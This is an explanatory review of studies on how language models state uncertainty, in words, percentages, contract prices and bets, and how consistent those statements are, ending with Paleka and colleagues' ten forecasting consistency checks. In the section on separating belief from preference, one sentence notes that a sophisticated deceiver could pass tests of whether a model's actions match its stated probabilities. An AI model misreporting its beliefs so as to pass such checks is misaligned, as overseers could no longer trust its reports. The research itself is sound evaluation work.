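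The models could use any phrase in the round trip, so Petridis and colleagues calculated each model's minimum error from the number of different values it gave in the last step. For comparison, a model that always answered "equally likely", whatever the number, would have an average error of 25 points.

| Model | Different values returned | Minimum error, 25/*k* | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
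| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 17 | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

The best models lose little more than the eleven-word forecaster above. Four small models (the last three in the table and Qwen 14B) did worse than always answering "equally likely", and Mistral 7B's results were statistically indistinguishable from randomly paired numbers. The minimum is only a rough guide, because a model that gives different numbers for the same word returns more values and so gets a lower minimum. Some of the large errors may also come from models reversing the scale. After some models got the direction wrong in trial runs, Petridis and colleagues added a line to the basic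 prompt stating that higher numbers always mean more likely, but they left it out of the round-trip prompts.

A small round-trip error doesn't show that a model uses words as people do. A model that chose "unlikely" for 35% and then read "unlikely" as 35% would make no error, but people would take the word to mean about 20%. Petridis and colleagues conclude that self-consistency and agreement with human norms are only loosely related, though they don't give a correlation coefficient. Qwen 14B and Llama 3 8B did badly on both, which suggests some connection among the weakest models.

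### Reading another speaker's hedge

A model that summarizes a report has to interpret what someone else meant by "probable" separately from its own estimate of the claim. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) gave ten models sentences about what a named speaker believed and asked how probable the speaker thought the statement was. On statements that were impossible to check, such as how many pets someone's boss has, seven of the ten models were closer to the typical human answer than individual people were.

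The models did worse on trivia statements that were plainly true or false. The speaker's hedge should mean the same in both cases, but the six best models rated it 7.0 points lower on average when the statement was false. For "possible", the difference was 49.5 points. The models' own opinions of the statements distorted their reading of the speaker's opinion. People showed the same tendency, but much more weakly.

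That result describes models from 2024. The newer models tested by Petridis and colleagues match human numbers well, but they were given each word without a speaker or a statement, so the distortion may or may not have gone. Repeating the 2024 experiment on current models would show whether it remains.

### The word a model chooses

The best models choose words well when they are given the probability. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of simulated risk estimates and asked them to pick one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 chose the same phrase in all ten repeats of every case, and its choices were within 8 points, on average, of the middle of the range that experts assign to the phrase. Most of the other models, which were smaller, were off by 24 to 41 points. Stating the most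 likely value in the prompt did not help them, so their errors came from choosing the phrase rather than from summarizing the estimates.

It is harder to test how well a model chooses words for its own confidence, because the correct number isn't given. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured a model's confidence in a sentence as the share of its other sampled answers that did not contradict that sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences in which the model used a given hedge. This method allows a model to use "perhaps" to mean 80%, as long as it does so consistently.

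The 13 models Liu and Cohan tested were only partly consistent in how much confidence each hedge expressed. GPT-5's average confidence when using a hedge on one set of questions differed from its confidence in new answers with that hedge by 11 points on the same set and 26 points on other sets. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the differences were 8 and 12 points. Most models appeared to rank their hedges consistently across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Excluding the unhedged sentences lowered the rank correlation for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 0.88 to 0.27.

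A related test is how often answers with a given hedge turn out to be right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human values for 115 phrases and then fitted a separate set of values that best predicted when a model's answers were correct. These are the results for GPT-4o on science questions:

| Phrase | Human value | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
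| absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o's "I think" was a better sign of a correct answer than its "almost certain". The zero for "likely" should not be taken literally, because the fit used only 300 questions. Values for rare phrases are therefore unstable, and several phrases share exactly the same value. Even so, the values people assign to these phrases can be a poor guide to a model's hedges. On a set of school mathematics problems, they did worse than chance at separating GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones.

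All these experiments prompted the models for hedges or gave them a list to choose from. Without such a prompt, models often do not hedge. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a missing hedge is only weak evidence that an answer is right.

### Hedge and percentage on the same question

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, used one prompt to have 80 models answer difficult multiple-choice questions, hedge each answer in words and add a numerical uncertainty score. Another model then scored how certain the hedges sounded. These scores were better calibrated than the models' own numbers and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The words and the numbers therefore expressed different levels of confidence,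 even though both were in the same response.

Part of the advantage of words may come from the scoring. Small models often failed to follow the instructions, and the judge tended to score those responses as very uncertain. Many of them were also wrong, which made the hedges look more informative than they were. The distortion that Belem and colleagues found could have a similar effect. If the judge can detect that an answer is false, it may score "probably" as less certain, and the score then reflects information from the judge's training as well as the hedge. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tries to prevent this by instructing several judge models not to use background knowledge and giving them human ratings of common hedges. Those ratings come from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author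 and found that most models express confidence poorly in words unless the prompt is carefully designed.

Labelled categories and numbers also differ when no judge is involved. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), four models rated the same answers on a ten-step scale with labels and on a scale from 0 to 100. The two ratings were only partly correlated. Both predicted whether the model would later keep its answer or switch to "I don't know" better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. The labelled scale predicted that choice better for two Gemma models, and the 0-to-100 scale predicted it better for GPT-4o and a Qwen model, so neither format is just a noisier version of the other.

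None of these experiments measures how far a model's hedge is from its own percentage on a forecasting question. A direct test would ask for the two in separate sessions and treat the hedge as a range, as with rounded odds, so that "likely" and 62% count as agreeing. The range could come from the numbers the model gives for the word, which would test self-consistency, or from human surveys, which would test how readers understand it. Sorting both answers into "high" and "low" would be a mistake, because the cutoff can distort the comparison. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with confidence inferred from their behaviour. With a cutoff at 0.5, cases of too much hedging outnumbered cases of too little by 90 to 9, although the average difference between the two measures was close to zero.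 The imbalance arose mostly because the stated confidence almost never crossed the cutoff.

### When vagueness does harm

Holding words to this standard may seem unfair, since people often hedge to be vague. Their choice of hedge also has social influences, among which *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) lists hierarchy and the relationship between speaker and listener. "Likely" is precise enough for a forecaster who can't tell 65% from 75%. It is also precise enough for a reader deciding whether to take an umbrella, because every probability the word could reasonably mean leads to the same choice.

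Vague words do harm when a choice depends on where in the word's range the probability lies. Suppose a patient will take a drug only if the chance of severe nausea is below 25%. If a model estimates the chance at 30% but writes "unlikely", and the patient takes that to mean 20%, they will accept a risk they would have refused. The problem grows when a reader combines several such words. If two independent events are each "likely", the chance of both is 36% for a reader who takes the word to mean 60%, and 64% for one who takes it to mean 80%.

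Petridis and colleagues warn of errors like the patient's, because the models they tested give "unlikely" a higher number than people do. Their warning assumes that a model uses the same scale to choose words as to read them, which the round trip shows is false for several small models. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also found a bias in the other direction. Models tended to pick words that were too strong for the number, although GPT-5.4's bias was only about one point. A reader therefore can't correct for the error by shifting every hedge the same way.

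### Training models to choose matching hedges

One remedy is to train a model to use each hedge for a fixed range of confidence. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each training question and measured confidence in each answer as the share of the others that did not contradict it. They assigned "possible" to confidence from 40% to 55%, "likely" up to 70%, "quite likely" up to 80%, "very likely" up to 90% and "certain" above that. They had another model add the hedge to the answer, then trained the original model on the results. The training does not require knowing which answers are correct.

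They scored the outcome with a measure from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). Each answer scores 1 − |*D* − *C*|, where *D* is how certain the answer sounds and *C* is the model's measured confidence, and the scores are averaged so that every level of confidence counts equally. A model scores about 0.5 if its hedges are unrelated to its confidence. A 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when prompted to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. The improvement carried over to two other sets of trivia questions, while accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points across the three sets. A version trained to output a number scored 0.81, only slightly higher than the version trained to use words.

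A different list of hedges worked just as well, which suggests that the choice of words matters less than having a shared table of their meanings. But the judge that scored the answers had this table in its instructions, and an ordinary reader would not have it. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 70%, the survey median, would overestimate the probability of almost every answer that the table labels "likely".

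The method also inherits any error in the measured confidence. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples, training teaches it to call that answer certain. Eikema and colleagues tested only factual questions. The problem could be worse for forecasts. If a model named the incumbent in every sample, the table would label the incumbent's win "certain" even if its chance was 62%.

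## Contract prices and bets compared with stated probabilities

The fair price of a contract that pays one dollar if an event happens equals the event's probability, so asking for a price seems the simplest alternative to asking for a percentage, though the price someone names can also depend on their attitude to risk, on fees and on when the contract pays. Most experiments instead offer the model a bet and check whether its choice fits its stated probability. That choice also depends on the model's preferences, not only on the probabilities it assigns.

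### From a probability to a price

An agent who gives the event probability *p* and buys the contract at price *q* has an expected profit of

*p*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* − *q*.

A risk-neutral agent, who cares only about average profit, therefore buys the contract at prices below *p*, sells it at prices above *p* and is indifferent at *p*. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that traders push a market price towards their own estimates for the same reason.

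Risk aversion lowers the price a buyer will pay. Suppose the buyer has $100 and values money by its logarithm, so that every doubling brings the same benefit. For a contract that pays $100 if the incumbent wins, the highest acceptable price *b* satisfies

0.62 ln(200 − *b*) + 0.38 ln(100 − *b*) = ln 100,

which gives about $49, well below the fair price of $62. The same buyer would pay at most $28 for a contract on the incumbent's defeat. The two prices total $77 for contracts that together always pay $100, so a complement check would report incoherence even though the underlying probabilities are 62% and 38%. No one could use these prices for a Dutch book, because the buyer would not also sell at them. The effect depends on the stakes: for a one-dollar contract, the same buyer would pay within about a tenth of a cent of 62 cents.

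With a fee of 2 cents per trade, a risk-neutral agent buys only below 60 cents and sells only above 64. Waiting for payment also lowers the price, and the effect is larger for distant events. If the contract pays in two years and money can earn 5% a year elsewhere, its price today is 0.62/1.05², or about 56 cents. The price of the contract on defeat falls in the same proportion, so the two prices total about 91 cents. Dividing each price by the total recovers 62% and 38%.

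### Four questions about a price

Questions about a contract's price can sound interchangeable but have different answers. The table uses the same cautious buyer, a contract that pays $100, and a market price of $70.

| Question | Answer | What affects it besides the buyer's own probability |
|---|---|---|
| What is the fair price? | $62 | Nothing, if there are no fees or delays |
| What is the most you would pay? | $49 | Wealth and attitude to risk |
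| What is the least you would sell for? | $54 for a contract you own, $72 to issue a new one | Wealth, attitude to risk, and whether you already own the contract |
| What does the market charge? | $70 | Other people's beliefs and preferences, which alone set this price |

The owner of a contract accepts less than the fair price because selling removes a risk. Someone who issues a new contract wants more than the fair price because issuing it creates a risk for them. A model asked what a contract "is worth" could be giving any of these prices.

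Even a market price is an imperfect measure of probability. *Prediction Markets as Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) describes a disagreement on this point. Wolfers and Zitzewitz reported in 2004 that prices track event probabilities well on average, while Manski warned in 2006 that prices mix traders' beliefs with their attitudes to risk. A market can also have several prices at once. For the forecasting benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), Yang, Mahns and colleagues collected the last trade price and separate asking prices for Yes and No contracts. They note that fees can keep the Yes and No prices from summing to exactly one dollar.

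No experiment seems to have asked a language model to forecast an event by pricing a contract on it, then compared that price with the model's stated percentage for the same event. Andrews and Sarkar instead ask for probabilities and then treat them as betting prices. Yang and colleagues show the model the market price but ask for a probability, and *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) gives the model the market's probability as a starting point to revise.

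A direct test would ask the model for the fair price of a small contract with no fee and immediate payment. Some of the contracts should pay an amount other than one dollar, because otherwise a model could pass by restating its usual percentage in cents. At a probability of 62%, a contract that pays $40 has a fair price of $24.80, so the experimenter would need to check the model's arithmetic separately, as with odds.

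### Bets at market odds

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues asked seven models how confident they were that an event would happen, then offered them a bet on it at market odds. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models. The 366 questions came from the forecasting site Metaculus and opened after the models' training data ended. Pal and colleagues measured confidence both as a verbalized probability and as a token probability.

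Each model had $100 to bet. In one version, its goal was to maximize the expected amount of money, so it should have bet everything on the side whose probability, by its own estimate, exceeded the price. In the other, the goal was to maximize the expected logarithm of its money. The best bet is then a fraction of the $100 given by the Kelly criterion:

(*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*),

where *p* and *q* are the probability and price of the side it bets on. A model that gives the incumbent 62% should bet $24 on a win at a price of 50 cents. If the price is 70 cents, it should bet on defeat, even though it thinks a win is more likely.

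Comparing the dollars on each side would be misleading if models could split their money. Yang and colleagues show that a bettor with the logarithmic goal who must spend the whole budget puts $62 on a win and $38 on defeat, whatever the price. At 70 cents, this buys about 89 contracts on the win and 127 on defeat, so the bettor ends up with more money if the incumbent loses. Pal and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for a bet on only one side.

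They first checked that the models understood the task, using a fair coin that the market priced at either 25% or 75% for heads. GPT-4o and both Gemini models made the best possible bet every time, and only Gemma 2 9B ever chose the wrong side.

The models did much worse on real forecasts. No model bet on the side implied by its stated confidence more than 79% of the time, with either goal or either measure of confidence. The GPT models bet against their confidence more often than with it. With the logarithmic goal, most models would have come closer to the best bet by betting nothing or by treating every event as 50% likely. Still, the sides each model picked under the two goals had a correlation of about 0.9, so the choices were not random.

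The betting prompt showed the market price and told the model to form its own estimate, so the model's probability may have changed. A model that moves only part of the way towards the market price should still bet on the same side. But a model that adopts the market price has no reason to prefer either side, and because the prompt required a bet, about half of its bets could contradict its earlier confidence by chance. This could explain much of the mismatch for some models, but it doesn't easily explain why the GPT models chose the wrong side more than half the time. Counting only which side a model bet on also treats a small difference between probability and price, such as 62% against 61 cents, the same as a large one.

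Good calibration did not guarantee consistent bets. Pal and colleagues measured calibration on 127 other questions with known outcomes and found that well-calibrated models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro were sometimes less consistent in their bets than much smaller models. The rank correlation between calibration and betting consistency ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, depending on the goal and the measure of confidence. These figures do not rule out a relationship, because with only seven models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant.

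Consistency also varied with the task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini bet very inconsistently, but they did best in another experiment, which tested whether models defend their high-confidence answers when a user challenges them.

### One threshold in eight framings

A bet is only one way to present a decision. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, presented the same decision in eight ways and then trained small models to make it consistently. Let *a* be the cost of acting when the event does not happen, and *m* the cost of failing to act when it does. Acting has the lower expected cost if the event's probability is at least

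*t* = *a*/(*a* + *m*).

If *a* is 100 and *m* is 500, the threshold is 1/6. All eight framings below have that threshold:

| Framing | What acting means |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Pay 100 to avert a loss of 600 |
| Insurance | Pay a premium of 100 to cover a loss of 600 |
| Bet | Stake 100 to win 500 |
| Contract | Pay a price of 100 for a possible net profit of 500 |
| Contingency fee | Give up a flat fee of 100 for 600 if the event happens |
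| Sale of an asset | Turn down 100 today for 600 if the event happens |
| Relative losses | Avoid a mistake that costs five times as much as acting needlessly |
| Relative rewards | Try for a reward five times as large as the one for correctly holding back |

In the contract framing, the model sees a price and either buys or passes, so its choice shows only whether its probability is above or below the threshold set by that price.

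The six models came from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families, and the largest had 12 billion parameters. Yamin and colleagues wrote 200 cases from public data on subjects such as loan defaults, student dropout and machine failures. They first asked each model five times for the probability of the event, with no decision attached, and averaged the answers. In a new session, they gave the model the same case with a decision to make and asked for both a probability and an action. This design separates two errors: a model can change its probability when payoffs appear, or choose an action that contradicts the probability in the same answer.

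Before training, when the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Adding payoffs also moved their probabilities by about 16 to 24 points, after allowing for sampling noise. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced contradictory decisions to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models, but the others still contradicted themselves on 15% to 50% of decisions.

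The training examples paired a model's own earlier probability with the action that follows from it. They never used the actual outcome, so they trained models to be consistent rather than accurate. Yamin and colleagues left some framings out of training to test whether models had learned the general rule.

Training on direct answers reduced contradictory decisions for every model. Most of the gain carried over to new subjects, but less carried over to new framings. When training excluded a whole class of framings, such as both the bet and the contract, between 16% and 43% of decisions in those framings still contradicted the stated probability. Including one framing from the class in training reduced these contradictions.

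Training on written reasoning brought three of the larger models below 2% on framings they had practised. But three models did worse on classes excluded from training than their untrained versions did with a step-by-step prompt. Those models had learned to handle particular payoff structures better than to work out a new one.

The stated probabilities showed the opposite pattern. After direct-answer training, payoffs shifted them by only 2 to 12 points. New framings increased this shift by at most 2 points, while new subjects doubled or tripled it.

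### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

Prices can be misleading even when the probabilities are given. A 90% chance of $10 and a 30% chance of $30 are both worth $9 on average. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people often choose the safer of two such gambles but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. They replicated this result, called preference reversal, in Las Vegas two years later. One explanation is that people focus on the size of the prize when setting a price in dollars and on the chance of winning when choosing.

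A preregistered experiment in 2026 found the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of gambles and asked for the choice and each selling price in separate sessions, ten times each, at every model's lowest and highest reasoning settings. For each pair, let *c* be the share of choices that favoured the safer gamble, and *v* the share of price comparisons that did, with ties split evenly. The inconsistency rate is

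*c*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *c*)*v*.

If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, and the two responses are independent, its choices and prices will disagree 59% of the time (0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35).

The average rate was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. Random answers would give 50%, so the rate alone does not establish a preference reversal. But random answers would disagree equally often in both directions, and the models' answers did not:

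| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Smallest total that the shares *c* and *v* allow | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The last row is the average of |*c* − *v*|, the disagreement that remains even if the choices and prices are paired as favourably as possible. Models were rarely inconsistent when one gamble was plainly better than the other, so they could compare gambles in simple cases. Higher reasoning settings reduced inconsistency in all four models, but these settings can change several things, and the experiment did not separate their effects.

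The prompts stated every probability, so the models did not need to forecast anything. An experimenter who inferred the probabilities from the prices could still get them wrong. If a model's selling price for the 30% chance of $30 was $12, the experimenter would infer that it believed the chance was 40%.

### Separating belief from preference

A mismatch between a model's stated probabilities and its actions may come from its preferences instead of its beliefs, which is the main difficulty in comparing the two. If a model gives an event a 30% probability but refuses to pay 20 cents for a contract that pays one dollar if the event happens, the 30% may not reflect what the model expects, or the model may avoid gambling. Pal and colleagues tried to control for this by telling models what to maximize, but a model may not follow that instruction.

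In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two tests that do not require a known utility function, a numerical description of how much an agent values each outcome. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a medical condition. Separately, they asked the models to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

Suppose a model states a 30% probability of a condition for each patient in a large group, then diagnoses some of them. If the 30% reflects everything the model knows about their risk, the patients it diagnoses should be no more likely to have the condition than the rest. If they are more likely to have it, the diagnoses contain information that the stated probability leaves out. A preference for caution could explain how many patients the model diagnoses, but not why those patients are more likely to have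 the condition.

The other test checks whether the model shifts steadily towards actions that are more valuable when the patient has the condition as its stated probability of the condition rises. The model fails only if no set of values would make its choices fit this pattern.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's actions helped predict the condition even when its stated probability was already known. Including the actions reduced prediction error by an average of about 5% to 6% for the strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 at both settings, and by 15% for Llama. In nine combinations, the actions clearly shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The results were inconclusive in six, and Llama violated the pattern on one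 task.

They also asked for the same probability while telling the models that their answers would be scored by squared error. GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's answers changed about as much as they did between repeats of the standard question, but Llama's changed more.

These tests still assume that the value a model places on an action can depend on whether the patient has the condition, but not on other details in the description. A model that preferred to diagnose older patients regardless of their risk could fail the information test if age predicts the condition. Without this assumption, preferences could explain any behaviour.

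Passing would not prove that the model believes its stated probabilities either. A model that acts and reports probabilities at random would pass the information test, and a sophisticated deceiver could pass both tests.

### Success and failure wordings of a given probability

Zhang and colleagues' three-model test showed that advice can also change when a prompt gives the chance of failure instead of the chance of success. In their full test of seven models on 240 scenarios, the recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases, but it switched directly between yes and no in only 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" with the success wording to "no" with the failure wording.

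In the three-model test, stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced the share of changed recommendations from about a third to 6.7%, close to the rate between repeats of an identical prompt. Instructing the models to identify both probabilities themselves and base their advice on them reduced the share only to 22.8%.

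## An event and its negation: ten consistency checks on forecasting models

A prompt that states a 70% chance of success implies a 30% chance of failure, so a model only has to treat the two wordings as equivalent. A forecasting question gives neither probability, so to be consistent, a model asked about an event and its complement in separate sessions has to produce two forecasts that sum to 1.

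In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed judging a model by whether its answers are logically consistent when no one can yet tell whether they are correct. Paleka and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed simple checks such as negation on one-sentence forecasting questions. But each check had its own improvised measure of inconsistency, so scores on different checks were hard to compare. Paleka and Tramèr then took part in the larger 2024 study, which put ten checks on a common scale.

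### From one question to a linked set

Paleka and colleagues started from yes-or-no questions, each with a title, detailed resolution criteria and a date. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated 1,000 more from news articles. All of these resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. A third set of 900 questions has resolution dates extending to 2028.

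News articles mostly report things that happened, so questions based on them would resolve "yes" too often. A language model therefore rewrote the questions to be about other companies, countries or products. For example, a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China became one about Ford in the United States. A model with internet access then looked up the outcomes, with an error rate below 5%.

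GPT-4o wrote the related questions. A negation or a paraphrase needs only one base question, but most of the other checks combine two or three. Random combinations produce questions no one would ask, such as SpaceX's value given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest, so a model scored 2,000 combinations for relevance and the researchers kept the best 200 for each check. Another GPT-4o call rejected sets that lacked the intended logical structure.

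| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(*A*) + P(not *A*) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(*A*) = P(*A* in other words) |
| Consequence | P(*A*) is no larger than P(*B*) if *A* implies *B* |
| And | P(*A* and *B*) is no larger than P(*A*) or P(*B*), and no smaller than P(*A*) + P(*B*) − 1 |
| Or | P(*A* or *B*) is no smaller than P(*A*) or P(*B*), and no larger than P(*A*) + P(*B*) |
| And–or | P(*A*) + P(*B*) = P(*A* and *B*) + P(*A* or *B*) |
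| But | P(*A* or *B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B* but not *A*) |
| Conditional | P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) = P(*A* and *B*) |
| Two-step conditional | P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*) = P(*A*, *B* and *C*) |
| Expected evidence | P(*A*) = P(*A* given *B*) × P(*B*) + P(*A* given not *B*) × (1 − P(*B*)) |

The forecasters answered every question separately. They were based on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. Several models were tested twice, once answering directly and once writing out their reasoning first. Most forecasters answered 500 sets of questions per check, but o1-preview answered only 50 because of its cost.

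### The arbitrage metric

A Dutch book shows that two probabilities conflict but does not by itself measure how badly, because a trader who could bet any amount at the forecaster's stated prices would make an unlimited profit from even a tiny inconsistency. Paleka and colleagues avoid this by treating the forecaster as a logarithmic market maker, an automated dealer whose price moves as the trader bets. A trader who moves the price of a contract from *p*₀ to *p*₁ earns ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₀ if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*₁) − ln(1 − *p*₀) if it doesn't.

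Suppose the forecaster gives *a* for an event and *b* for its complement. The trader moves the first price to some value *p* and the second to 1 − *p*, so that the two add up to 1. If the event happens, the trader's profit on both contracts together is

2 ln *p* − ln *a* − ln(1 − *b*).

If it doesn't happen, the profit is

2 ln(1 − *p*) − ln(1 − *a*) − ln *b*.

Raising *p* increases the first profit and reduces the second. The trader can therefore guarantee the most by choosing the *p* that makes them equal:

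*p*/(1 − *p*) = √[*a*(1 − *b*) / ((1 − *a*)*b*)].

Putting this value back into either expression gives the arbitrage profit:

*V* = −2 ln[√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)].

When *b* = 1 − *a*, the square roots become *a* and 1 − *a*, which sum to 1, so the profit is zero.

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its complement. The two products are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Their square roots, 0.4472 and 0.5477, sum to 0.9949, so *V* = −2 ln 0.9949, or about 0.01. The trader gets this by moving the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. With a one-dollar market maker's subsidy, the guaranteed profit is about one cent. This pair just fails, because Paleka and colleagues set the threshold for failing any of the ten checks at 0.01.

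A gap of the same size gives a larger profit when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.90, which is also 0.10 away from 1, but they give a profit of 0.057, more than five times that of the previous pair. The measures in the 2023 work were mostly linear and would have given both pairs the same score. Near 0 or 1, a smaller gap is also enough to fail the check. For example, probabilities of 0.97 and 0.08 add up to 1.05 and give a profit of 0.013.

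The same formula applies to a paraphrase, with the answer to the reworded question replacing 1 − *b*. For the other checks, the trader again seeks the largest profit that is the same in every possible outcome, usually numerically. If prices instead stay fixed and stakes are limited, a linear program can find the guaranteed profit across many linked questions.

### Allowing for sampling error

The second measure, the frequentist metric, asks whether an inconsistency is larger than sampling error would produce. Imagine a forecaster who simulates the future 400 times and reports the share of runs in which the event happens. If the forecaster runs new simulations for the complement, the two shares will rarely sum to exactly 1. For negation, the metric is

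|*a* + *b* − 1| / √[*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*) + 0.001],

where the small constant prevents division by zero. A pair fails if the result exceeds 0.129, which corresponds to a 99% range for 400 simulations. The pair (0.5, 0.59) scores 0.128 and passes, and (0.5, 0.6) scores 0.143 and fails.

So the two metrics nearly agree for negation. The frequentist metric adds the most in checks that multiply several answers, because it accounts for how errors in each answer carry through to the product. o1-mini failed 30% of sets by the arbitrage metric and 45% by the frequentist one on the two-step conditional check with questions from the forecasting sites.

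The 400 simulations are a convention, not an estimate of how much any real model's answers vary. Paleka and colleagues left that measurement to later work, but the variation affects what the failure rates mean. If a model's answers near 50% vary between repeats with a standard deviation of 5 points, about 16% of its negation pairs will fail the threshold through noise alone.

### Failures and their link to accuracy

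The table shows o1-mini's failure rates by the arbitrage metric and, for each check, the correlation across all forecasters between inconsistency and Brier score. Lower is better for both measures, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | o1-mini failures, forecasting sites | o1-mini failures, news | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
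|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And–or | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two-step conditional | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

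Paraphrases caused o1-mini almost as many failures as negations, so the word "not" was apparently not its main difficulty. Random variation between answers is unlikely to explain so many failures. A 58% failure rate for probabilities near 50% would require repeated answers to one question to have a standard deviation of about 13 points, and a forecaster that noisy would be of little use anyway. Negation did make the checks harder for other models. For example, when GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning on the questions about events up to 2028, it failed 49% of negation checks and 37% of paraphrase checks.

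A stronger model was sometimes less consistent. On news questions, GPT-4o mini, answering without written reasoning, failed 43% of negation checks and 27% of paraphrase checks, while o1-mini, the stronger model, failed 52% and 53%. However, GPT-4o mini failed 88% of conditional checks, compared with 66% for o1-mini. One would expect this if GPT-4o mini defaults to a probability of 50% more often, since that answer passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional check.

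Paleka and colleagues calculated the correlations from only 14 forecasters on the questions from forecasting sites and 12 on the news questions. The negation check's correlation of −0.36 on the news questions has an approximate 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.27, which includes zero, so it doesn't show that consistent forecasters are less accurate on news. The check's correlation of 0.60 on the other questions has an interval from 0.10 to 0.86. Both intervals are too narrow because they assume independent forecasters, and five of the models behind the 14 forecasters appear twice, once with written reasoning and once without.

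Some of the results also depend on the metric. On questions from forecasting sites, switching from the arbitrage metric to the frequentist metric raises the correlation from 0.20 to 0.77 for the expected-evidence check and from 0.20 to 0.67 for the "but" check, with the same forecasts and outcomes. A ranking of the ten checks by these correlations would therefore mean little.

The conditional check is the clearest exception. Its correlation was at least 0.69 with both metrics on both question sets, and the interval for its 0.92 correlation runs from 0.76 to 0.98. It was also a better predictor of accuracy than errors on the knowledge test MMLU, which correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 on news questions. The two-step version performed similarly well. Consistency about conditionals therefore helped identify the better forecasters among these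 2024 models, but consistency about negations did not do so reliably.

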